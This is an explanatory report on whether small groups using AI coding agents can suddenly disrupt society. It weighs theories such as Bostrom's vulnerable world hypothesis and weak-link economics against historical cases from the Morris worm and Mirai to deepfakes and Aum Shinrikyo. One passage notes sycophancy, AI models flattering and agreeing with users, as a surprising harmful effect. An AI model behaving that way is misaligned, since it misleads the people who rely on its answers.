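# Can small groups using AI cause sudden disruption to society?

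## What counts as a small-group project and as a sudden disruption

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools can now write, run and correct computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. One person or a few people can use them to make software and other products that once needed a larger team. For example, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, in January 2026 and said he "didn't write one line of code" for it (Carrier Management, 2026).

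AI tools might make it more likely that a small group will suddenly disrupt society. If building things costs little, far more people can attempt projects that affect everyone, and a few may succeed. This argument applies to both a cheap rival to an overpriced service and a tool for mass fraud. But it has a gap, because people can build things that nobody wants or that change nothing for anyone else. The question therefore needs definitions tight enough to distinguish a disruption from a clever piece of software.

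### Working limits

A small group means about ten people or fewer doing the core work when the project takes effect. Core work is designing, building and running the project. The count excludes the thousands of people who made the operating system, cloud servers and AI model it relies on, because if they counted, no group would be small. It also excludes later hires, so a firm of four that disrupts a market in March and employs 200 people by December still counts. The limit of ten is arbitrary, and a limit of three or thirty would give a different list of cases.

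A sudden disruption means a documented change in markets, security, law or behaviour beyond the project's own users, within about a year of the project's start and before institutions have adjusted. This excludes predictions and excited posts, as well as an app that has a million users but affects nobody else. It also excludes slower changes, because courts, regulators and competitors have time to adapt to them, though some of these matter more than anything that happens within a year. The one-year limit and the decision to count from the project's start are both judgment calls. If someone works on a program for three years and it then spreads in a week, the project fails a strict reading of the test, but outsiders would still experience the change as sudden, so such a case is best reported as borderline.

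The list of places to look for an effect is deliberately broad. In *Generalized Disruption*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) argue that AI will affect not only product markets but also politics, social life, labour markets, and the ownership of resources that few people had fought over before. For example, San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, and the New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for using its articles to train AI models at a time when the rules on such use were loose. The two economists also expect these domains to interact. Job losses may feed political extremism, for instance, while AI weakens the democratic institutions that would normally respond with retraining or benefits. However, most of the actors in their chapter are large firms and governments, and they set no time limit for the effects. Their work therefore supports looking for effects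 in many places, but it does not show that ten people can cause one.

### Two other meanings of "disruption"

The business use of "disruption" goes back to Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who used "disruptive innovation" for one particular way new firms displace established ones. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to his study of disk-drive makers. Established makers tended to lead when a new kind of drive improved on what customers already valued, such as storage capacity. When a new drive was worse by those measures but smaller, lighter or more rugged, newcomers led and the established makers languished or failed. Disruptive newcomers start with customers at the bottom of the market or with people who had not bought that kind of product before, and established firms see little reason to pursue such thin margins.

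By this standard, even the ride-hailing company Uber was not a true disruptor in Christensen's view, the World Economic Forum (2016) reported. Christensen and colleagues complain that writers now apply the word to any threat or change. Their search for the theory's terms found 66,773 general-interest articles but only 133 in management journals. This report uses the word in a broad sense, close to the usage they object to. Disruption in Christensen's sense can take a decade and hurt hardly anyone except a rival's shareholders, so it differs from the harm done by a computer worm, which can shut hospitals in a day without displacing any firm.

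Researchers who study science use the word for a citation measure, the disruption index. Take one paper and sort the later papers into three piles: those that cite it and none of its references (*A* papers), those that cite both it and its references (*B*), and those that cite only its references (*C*). The index is

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

The disruption score runs from −1, when all later work that cites a paper also cites its sources, to 1, when none of it does. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) computed the score for millions of papers, patents and software projects and found that it falls as teams grow. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a heavily cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a paper in the top 5% for disruption.

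That title doesn't answer whether small groups can suddenly disrupt society, because the index counts references in later work and doesn't measure effects on jobs, laws or safety. The small teams' papers also tended to be recognized late. On a measure of delayed recognition, papers by one or two people scored four times as high as papers by ten. For software, the index hardly distinguishes between projects, since 69% of the code bases had the maximum score of 1.

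Specialists also dispute the measure. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 on the basis of only three later papers. When they broke down another team's data by country, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with 57.5% and 56% of their articles scoring above zero, compared with 26.9% for China. They conclude that the index reflects referencing habits. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, defend the index in a narrower role, as a sign that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, which is the most visible one on the same subject. Under either interpretation, the finding is about papers replacing other papers.

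### The four steps, from idea to public response

Between an idea and a disruption lie four steps: build, reach, effect and response. An invented example shows how each can fail.

A teacher working alone in the evenings makes an app that monitors the online booking pages of a country's public clinics. When a patient cancels, the app immediately books the free appointment for its user. The build step, getting to a working version, takes her three weeks with a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises software over many steps). This step would have failed if the booking pages had rejected automated requests, or if the app had kept booking appointments in the wrong town.

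Next she puts the app in an app store, where almost nobody finds it for three weeks. Then a user's short video spreads, and by the twelfth week 200,000 people have installed the app. Without the video, the app would have been good but had only forty users.

The third step is the effect on people who don't use the app. Patients who book by telephone used to get many of the cancelled appointments, and now they get almost none. By week 14 their usual wait has risen from 9 days to 16. This step could also have failed. If most cancelled appointments had gone unused before, the app's users would have gained and nobody else would have noticed.

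Society's response comes last. The company that runs the booking system limits automated requests in week 21, and the health ministry issues a rule on fair access in the tenth month. If the company had set its limit in week 7, the app would have been stopped while it was still only a nuisance. The case meets the definition because the harm to other patients came before the response and within a year.

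The steps need separate treatment, as an example shows, again with invented numbers. Say half of all attempts produce a working product, one working product in a hundred reaches a large public, one in ten of those changes anything for outsiders, and institutions react too slowly half the time. Then one attempt in 4,000 ends in a sudden disruption. A tool that makes every build succeed raises that to one in 2,000. It can add more disruptions than that only if it also helps with the later steps or brings in more people to try. Ten times as many attempts would mean ten times as many disruptions only if the new attempts were as good as the old ones.

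### Three generations of building tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI tools for software into three generations by how much work the person still does.

Autocomplete tools, which came first, suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. The first widely adopted one was GitHub Copilot, launched by GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Demirer and colleagues date the launch to June 2022, while *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates it to June 2021 and a forerunner to July 2019. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT followed from November 2022, but with these the programmer copies code from the chat window into the project by hand.

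The second generation, from early 2025, consists of agents that work alongside a person. The person describes a task, and the agent navigates the existing code, edits several files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. The person watches, approves changes and can step in at any time.

Third-generation agents work on their own. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A programmer assigns it a task as they would to a colleague, and the agent starts a rented computer in the cloud, makes the changes, tests them and submits them for review. The second and third generations overlap, as Demirer and colleagues admit. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, and the practical difference is how big the task is and how closely anyone supervises it.

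AI agents existed before they worked well. AutoGPT and several similar programs could already write files and retry in 2023, but *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reports that the best model of the time solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. *Agentic Much?*, a 2026 study of coding agents on GitHub, lists more than two dozen.

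Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI tool, with little or no reading of the code. Journalists often use the phrase more loosely, for any programming with AI help. The narrow sense matters because it includes people who cannot read code, whom data on programmers tend to miss. Demirer and colleagues, for example, leave out Replit and Lovable, two vibe-coding products aimed mainly at non-developers.

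A release is a packaged version of a program that its makers offer to users, usually with a version number and a list of changes. The number of releases is a stricter measure than the amount of code written. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools have raised the amount of code written far more than the number of releases.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only ten minutes for each. At that success rate, if a product requires ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, the system has about a one in a thousand chance of completing all ten.

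Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI tool than without it, so it depends on what they could already do as well as on what the tool can do. An AI system that writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, may give no uplift to a fraudster who already writes them well.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. This mostly affects the response step, because the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

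### What to record about each case

Stories about small projects tend to mention whatever is most surprising, which makes the projects hard to compare. This report therefore uses the same seven-entry record for each case discussed later. The record for the clinic app follows.

| Entry | The clinic app (invented) |
|---|---|
| People | One, working evenings |
| Time | 3 weeks to a first release, 14 to a measurable effect |
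| Money | $300 for an AI subscription and a server |
| Existing parts reused | The AI model, the clinics' booking pages, the app store |
| Route to users or targets | App-store listing, then one widely shared video |
| Measured effect on outsiders | Usual wait for telephone patients up from 9 days to 16 |
| Response and its delay | Limit on automated requests 7 weeks after the effect; ministry rule in the tenth month |

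The first three entries are misleading without the fourth. "One person, three weeks, $300" describes the app but leaves out the booking system it depends on, which may have taken hundreds of people several years to build. For a harmful project, the fifth entry is the route to its targets, such as a list of email addresses or a flaw in widely used software. The sixth entry is the hardest to fill. Downloads, registered accounts and press coverage give some indication of reach, but they don't measure an effect on outsiders, so the entry has to stay empty if nobody has measured one.

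### What each kind of evidence can answer

A controlled trial gives some people an AI tool, withholds it from others and compares the results. If chance decides who gets the tool, the difference is probably due to the tool, so trials are the best evidence on uplift. But trials are narrow, because someone other than the participants has usually picked the task, and measurement ends when the task is done. Demirer told MIT Sloan that a lab experiment of this kind is "an artificial setting". A trial of ordinary length could not show whether the clinic app would find 200,000 users.

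Usage data show what large numbers of people do in their real work, including what they release. But programmers choose when to adopt the tools, and they may well start using an AI agent just as a busy project begins, which would make the agent look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues try to correct for this by matching each adopter with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. For autocomplete, their method gives an increase of about 40% in commits (saved bundles of code changes), compared with a productivity gain of roughly 26% in earlier field experiments. Usage data are also limited to what the platform records, which can include a project's users but rarely anyone else.

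Of these three kinds of evidence, only case reports can follow a single project through all four steps. One good report is enough to show that a small group can cause a sudden disruption, but case reports can't show how often this happens, because people write about the app that disrupted the clinics and ignore the many that failed.

Four other kinds of evidence supplement these. Theoretical models work out what would happen if, say, human review stays slow while coding gets fast, which helps researchers decide what to measure. Small groups caused disruptions long before generative AI, and those cases provide a basis for comparison. Test builds, in which researchers have an agent make a product and then examine it, provide evidence only about the build step. Data on price and access over time show how long only a few rich laboratories have a new ability before a teacher with $300 can use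 it.

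## Theoretical arguments for and against more frequent shocks

Coding agents let many more people build software, but theorists disagree about whether this will make shocks more frequent. Some argue that if enough people can do something disruptive, someone will. Others point out that AI does not speed up some work, such as earning customers' trust, and they expect easier software development to change little while that work stays slow.

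### Counting the people who could do it

The argument from numbers, or threshold argument, fits on one line:

expected disruptions per year = people able to build × share who try × share who succeed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skill for a certain kind of disruptive project, that one in 1,000 of them tries each year, and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. That gives an average of one disruption a decade. If a coding agent raises the number of people who can do it to 1,000,000, and the rates of trying and succeeding stay the same, the average rises to ten a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disruption in a year rises from about 10% to near certainty.

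The result depends on the two shares staying fixed while the number of able people grows a hundredfold. There is little reason to expect that, since the first 10,000 people spent years learning the skill and the 990,000 newcomers did not. Suppose the newcomers try just as often but succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, because they choose poor targets and can't tell when the agent has gone wrong. They would add 0.099 disruptions a year, so the hundredfold increase in able people would only double the total, to about 0.2.

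The share who try could also change, perhaps upwards. People with rare skills usually have good jobs and a lot to lose, while the newcomers may include many who already had a grievance or a plan and lacked only the skill. If one newcomer in 100 tries, and succeeds as often as the experts did, the total is about 99 a year. Plausible assumptions therefore give anything from 0.2 to 99 a year, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

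The formula also leaves out crowding, where one group's success reduces the chances of others. Ten apps aimed at the same overpriced service can't each disrupt it, and a software maker usually fixes a flaw once someone has exploited it. If all ten yearly disruptions in the example depended on one flaw, and the maker fixed it after five weeks, there would be about one disruption instead of ten.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

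The best-known version of the threshold argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his imagined history, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would rediscover it, and nobody could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

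His crucial premise is that for any action, however reckless or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would take it. Their motives might be hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. They would not need to cooperate, since a few hundred people each destroying one city would be enough to devastate civilization.

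The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist organizations would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions, he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

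Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to bring civilization down with a future technology. Suppose the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If 8,000 people are willing, civilization falls in every case where 8,000 or fewer are enough. Cutting their number to 4,000 prevents this only where between 4,000 and 8,000 are needed, which is about 8% of those cases.

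Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which is far worse than a sudden disruption needs to be. He also leaves open whether a technology that enables such devastation exists. But his argument also applies to smaller harms, which a larger fraction of people are probably willing to cause. He notes that far more people would take part in malicious hacking than would use a nuclear weapon. The threat of punishment also deters more of these people, which partly offsets their greater number.

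The argument also holds when no one intends harm. If ten developers could each release a dangerous tool, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 10%. With 1,000 developers, it is above 99.9%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the danger and act.

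One argument against more frequent shocks is that if an easy route to catastrophe existed, somebody would have found it by now. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) answers that people rarely find dangerous designs by chance, because random trial covers only a tiny part of the possibilities, whereas someone who understands the subject knows where to look. If AI supplies that understanding, the share of attempts that succeed might rise rather than fall as newcomers arrive.

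Nielsen also gives an example in which knowing how to make a weapon was not enough to make one. The weapons designer Ted Taylor thought one way of making a crude nuclear bomb was so simple that he refused to describe it. But the bomb needed plutonium, which governments control. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to discover something so destructive and so hard to control, but nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

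### Is there any sign of the trend?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responded sceptically to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He wrote that many people in technology claimed individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, but that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

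He also cited two other writers. Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

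This is a good reason to distrust any claim that technology has steadily given individuals more destructive power, but it's weaker evidence about rare events. If a disruption happens once a decade on average, more than a third of decades will pass without one. If a rarer kind went from happening once in 1,000 years to once in 100, a century of records could easily miss the change. Kelly's and Sandberg's remarks also concern lethal force, while the definition of sudden disruption includes changes to markets and laws that kill nobody.

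A commenter on Hanson's post raises another problem with cost per weapon, which is that a thief doesn't pay what the weapon cost to build. Similarly, a laboratory may spend billions of dollars on an AI model that other people can legally use for a monthly fee, or for free if the model is open-weight.

Hanson also worried that such arguments would lead governments to make bad policy by building it around extreme, unlikely scenarios, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". The surveillance that might stop a lone attacker could also serve a tyrant, so there are extreme scenarios on both sides.

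### Weak links

The opposing argument starts from the tasks that AI doesn't do. A weak link is the slowest necessary stage of production, and it limits total output however fast the other stages become. Slides for a February 2026 talk by the economist Charles Jones give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of a single faulty seal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take the idea from papers by Michael Kremer (1993) and Jones himself (2011), and use it to model economic growth. Their model contains many tasks, but two inputs are enough to show how it works:

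Y = (½X^r + ½H^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is total output, X is AI-made output such as code, and H is human effort, such as testing the product and finding out what customers want. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value well below 1 means both inputs are needed.

Take an elasticity of 0.25, roughly what economists have estimated from data on released software. Then r = −3. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling X gives

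Y = (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

a gain of about 21%. If X becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and Y = (½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. All the code in the world adds 26%, and the first doubling has already delivered four-fifths of that. The table shows how much depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Gain if X doubles | Gain if X rises tenfold | Gain if X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
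| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |
| 2 | 46% | 333% | No limit |

The weights of one half are also only illustrative. At an elasticity of 0.25, the cap would be 115% if X had a weight of nine-tenths and under 4% if it had a weight of one-tenth.

More importantly, output is capped only while humans supply H. If AI can replace the human effort too, both inputs can grow together, and doubling both doubles output without limit. History suggests that replacing human effort matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have vanished if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The paper is preliminary, and the two economists used ChatGPT to measure which tasks firms had automated, a step they call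 heroic.

Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast the remaining tasks are automated. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are automated. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the optimists' case against Jones. In the fastest scenario it discusses, growth rises to 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner.

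These forecasts are for whole economies, and a small group could disrupt a market even in a year when the economy grew by 2%. For small groups, the formula implies that AI helps most when it strengthens whatever they are worst at. A nurse who understands exactly what hospitals need but can barely program might have H = 1 and X = 0.1, which gives an output of about 0.13. If a coding agent raises her X to 1, her output rises nearly eightfold, whereas an expert whose X goes from 1 to 2 gains only 21%. Better programming helps the nurse until something else becomes her weak link.

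She also brings her own human effort. A million new builders means a million more people who can test products and talk to customers, so human effort is no longer fixed at 1 for society as a whole. The weak-link argument therefore applies much more strongly to what one established group can gain from AI than to how many groups will try. But newcomers all compete for the attention of the same public, which may limit the number of disruptions even if all their products work.

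### Complementary assets

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece explains why inventors so often lose to companies that copy them. He attributes this largely to complementary assets, the things a product needs besides its design, such as distribution, trust, support and legal permission. When a design is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever has these assets.

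His main example is the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI developed the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. MITS introduced the first personal computer, the Altair, but sank into obscurity after a burst of sales. IBM succeeded in 1981 with a machine whose components nobody considered advanced.

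AI might well make this worse for small groups, because an established firm can also use a coding agent to copy a rival's app in a few days. But Teece distinguishes assets tailored to a particular innovation from generic ones that anyone can use, such as the ordinary factory equipment that makes running shoes. Much of what a software product needs is closer to generic. A group of three can rent servers and payment services by the month and reach millions of phones through an app store. Trust and legal permission are harder to obtain, so the need for complementary assets should hold back a new bank far more than a new game.

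Teece's argument is about who profits from an innovation, but a small group can disrupt a market without profiting. Royal Crown lost its advantage because much larger companies also sold diet cola, which spread the product further than Royal Crown could have. If an established firm copies a small group's product and provides it to 100 million customers, the group may earn nothing and still have set off a sudden change in the market.

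### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI will change society gradually even if the technology itself advances fast. They say that before a new capability affects society, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to change around it. Each stage limits how quickly the change can happen. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century, even though the delay causes obvious problems.

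People who vibe-code an app for themselves are fairly early in this chain. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses individuals who create simple apps as his example of early adoption, with wider adaptation coming last.

Critics dispute the argument on different grounds. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, emphasizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that the obstacles lie outside the systems, so a better technical design won't remove them. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still differ in kind.

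Even if most hospitals and law firms take years to use AI well, a disruption by ten people requires only those ten to adopt it, and enthusiasts adopt new tools years before institutions do. Slow adoption by institutions may even make disruptions worse, since a regulator that takes three years to learn how coding agents work will also take longer to respond to what people do with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can have unexpected effects. They point out that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some harmful effects of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with their users. The election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened by the time they wrote, in 2025. Because effects are so hard to foresee, they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to cope with shocks and recover from them. Their reasons for expecting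 slow economic change are largely separate from their reasons for thinking that people can keep AI safe, so a reader can accept that offices will adopt AI slowly and still worry that someone will use it for fraud.

### Why harmful projects may escape some bottlenecks

Many of the obstacles to a lawful product come from needing other people's agreement. Customers must want it, investors must believe in it, and a regulator may have to approve it. A harmful project doesn't need willing customers. A computer worm, for example, spreads to computers whose owners never chose to install it, and its creator doesn't have to provide technical support.

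Harmful projects can also tolerate failure rates that would make a legitimate product, such as accounting software, useless. If a fraudulent message goes to a million people and fails 9,999 times in 10,000, it still deceives 100 of them. Unchecked AI output may be good enough for this kind of work, which would remove one of the human tasks that slow down legitimate firms.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". If production needs every link in a chain, damage to one of them causes large losses. His example is someone who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker can choose which link to damage, while a builder has to get every necessary stage right. In the two-input formula with an elasticity of 0.25, halving one input cuts output by 39%, while doubling it raises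 output by only 21%.

That calculation leaves out spare capacity and repairs. A hospital with good backups may recover in a day from an attack that would close another for weeks, and defenders can use AI to find their own weak points before attackers do. Harmful projects also have bottlenecks that lawful ones don't. Criminals can't openly advertise for staff or test an attack in public, and they need a way to collect stolen money without being traced. Better software doesn't supply scarce physical inputs, such as Taylor's plutonium. Bottlenecks are therefore weakest for harm that consists almost entirely of information, such as fraud and hacking.

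### Averages and extremes

Most measurements of AI tools report an average, such as how much faster a typical programmer works. Sudden disruptions are rare, extreme events, and how often they happen can change a lot while the average hardly changes.

Suppose that people start a million projects a year, that the projects' effects on outsiders follow a bell curve, and that a project causes a disruption if its effect is at least four standard deviations above the average. About 32 projects would cause disruptions. If a tool improved every project by half a standard deviation, about 233 would, seven times as many. If instead the average stayed the same but the spread of results widened by a quarter, about 690 would. Adding nine million worthless projects would lower the average but not the number of disruptions.

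Assuming a bell curve makes the increase in disruptions look especially large. If the effects of projects instead follow a power law, as the sizes of cities roughly do, very large effects are less unusual to begin with. For example, if projects become four times rarer with each doubling of their effect, a tool that increases every project's effect by 21% produces only 46% more disruptions. Even an accurate measure of average uplift isn't enough to determine whether there would be 46% more disruptions or seven times as many, because that depends on the shape of the curve at its far end, where there are few cases to count.

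## What small groups did before generative AI

People working alone or in small groups built disruptive things long before generative AI, and their record helps test the theories. Five of the six cases below are software projects by one person or a few people. The sixth is a religious cult's weapons programme, which had far more people and money than the others but still fell well short of its aims.

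### Five small projects and a large one

In October 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a worm, which *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines as a program that runs independently and can copy itself onto other machines. He released it on the evening of November 2. According to an FBI retrospective cited in *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* (Tom's Hardware), he meant no harm and only wanted to gauge the size of the internet. The worm copied itself much faster than he expected and reached a tenth of the internet within 24 hours. He and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

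The worm infected up to 6,000 computers and disrupted most major US research centres, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, though the GAO thought a few changes to the program could have caused a great deal. Dealing with it cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per site, according to the court that heard Morris's appeal.

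The internet then consisted of more than 500 networks, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*, and nobody was responsible for the security of the whole. The GAO's testimony to Congress, *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), listed this among the weaknesses that helped the worm spread. Of the six cases, this one most easily fits the definition of a sudden disruption, because one person caused it about a month after he started.

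Shawn Fanning began Napster as an 18-year-old student and taught himself Windows programming as he went. He released it in June 1999, and it let people search for music files on each other's computers and copy them for free. Record companies sued in December, and several American universities soon blocked Napster because it used so much of their network capacity. More than 26 million people were using it by February 2001, when an appeals court largely sided with the record companies. Napster went offline that July.

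Napster is a famous but borderline example. Within a year of its release, it affected people who didn't use it, such as students whose campus networks it slowed. But American album sales reached a record in 2000 and began to fall only in 2001, which is too late to meet the definition, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall was due to file sharing.

Bitcoin more clearly fails the test of sudden disruption. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in a paper in October 2008, after what he said was a year and a half of coding, and released the software in January 2009. Only a few enthusiasts noticed it in the first year. The first well-known purchase came in May 2010, when a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. The US Treasury's financial-crime office issued guidance on virtual currencies in March 2013. Bitcoin eventually had large effects on financial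 markets and crime, but governments had years to prepare for them.

In 2016, three Americans aged about 20 created Mirai, a program that took over poorly secured household devices, such as cameras and routers, and made them flood chosen websites with traffic. They sold attacks and wanted to knock rival hosts of the video game Minecraft offline. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. At the end of September, one of the three published the code. Three weeks later, other people used a version of it to attack Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites. Many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for several hours.

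In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. In January 2018 another anonymous programmer released FakeApp, which let people who couldn't program make such videos. In February Reddit closed the main forum for these videos, which had about 90,000 members.

DeepNude, a forerunner of today's image-abuse apps, followed in June 2019. It turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it within days, saying people were too likely to misuse it, but others had already saved copies and kept sharing them. That autumn a security company, Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. The count includes videos made with other tools, and it doesn't measure the harm to the women in them.

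The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan and, by some estimates, assets of nearly $1 billion. From about 1990 it tried to make biological and chemical weapons, using trained scientists, its own laboratories and eventually a purpose-built factory. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. The attacks shocked Japan, but Aum had wanted to kill far more people, and its factory never came close to producing the quantities it had planned.

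The following table gives the entries of the common record that describe how each project began.

| Case | People | Time to first release or use | Money | Existing parts reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | One student | About a month | Almost none | University computers; flaws in software already installed on others |
| Napster | One student, then a few friends | Several months | Little at first; venture capital from 2000 | A compressed music format; users' own CDs; campus networks |
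| Bitcoin | One person or a few, under a pseudonym | About 18 months | Unknown, probably little | Published cryptography; volunteers' computers |
| Mirai | Three | Unclear | Unknown, probably little | Other people's household devices |
| Face-swap video and DeepNude | One or a few for each tool | Unclear | Roughly the price of a good home computer | Free machine-learning software; pictures from the web |
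| Aum Shinrikyo | Dozens, within a much larger group | About four years to its first deaths | Many millions of dollars | Commercial equipment and materials |

The remaining entries cover what happened after the build step.

| Case | Route to users or targets | Measured effect on outsiders | Response and its delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | The internet | Up to 6,000 computers infected | Removal at most sites in 2 days; conviction after 14 months |
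| Napster | Word of mouth, especially among students | No fall in album sales in the first year | Lawsuit after 6 months; closure after 25 |
| Bitcoin | A mailing list and a free download | None in the first year | US Treasury guidance after 4 years |
| Mirai | The internet | Large websites out of reach for hours | Guilty pleas after 16 months |
| Face-swap video and DeepNude | Reddit, press coverage and shared copies | No measure of harm; 14,678 deepfake videos from all tools by autumn 2019 | Reddit ban within months; first US state laws in 2019 |
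| Aum Shinrikyo | Members who carried the weapon to the target | At least 21 deaths in two attacks | Police raids 9 months after the first deaths |

### Was building the obstacle?

All five software projects relied on things that other people had spent years making. Nakamoto's paper cites eight earlier works, and much of Bitcoin is a new combination of methods that cryptographers had already published. Napster depended on the music that millions of people had copied from CDs onto their computers before Fanning began writing it. Morris and the makers of Mirai exploited other people's mistakes.

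The projects also spread over a network, which took their creators almost no effort. After Morris released one copy of his worm, the next 6,000 were made without any further work from him. Aum had to manufacture every gram it used, and its members had to carry the weapon into the trains. This fits the argument that harm consisting almost entirely of information has the fewest bottlenecks.

Institutions responded slowly to all five projects relative to how fast the projects moved. Removing the worm from thousands of computers took only two days, but the worm had done most of its spreading within hours. DeepNude's creator withdrew the app before any regulator could act, and by then it was too late to recall the copies. The response to Aum was also slow, so slow responses don't distinguish these projects from Aum's. Japanese police raided the cult two days after the subway attack, but nine months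 after the deaths in Matsumoto. Aum had years to work with little interference and still couldn't build what it wanted.

Building was the main obstacle for Aum, and more money and staff did not remove it. Bitcoin was also hard to build. Cryptographers had wanted digital cash for decades, but nobody had found a design that worked without a central authority. The other projects needed skill but not genius. Morris, Fanning and the makers of Mirai were students or of student age, and each project took months at most once they had the idea.

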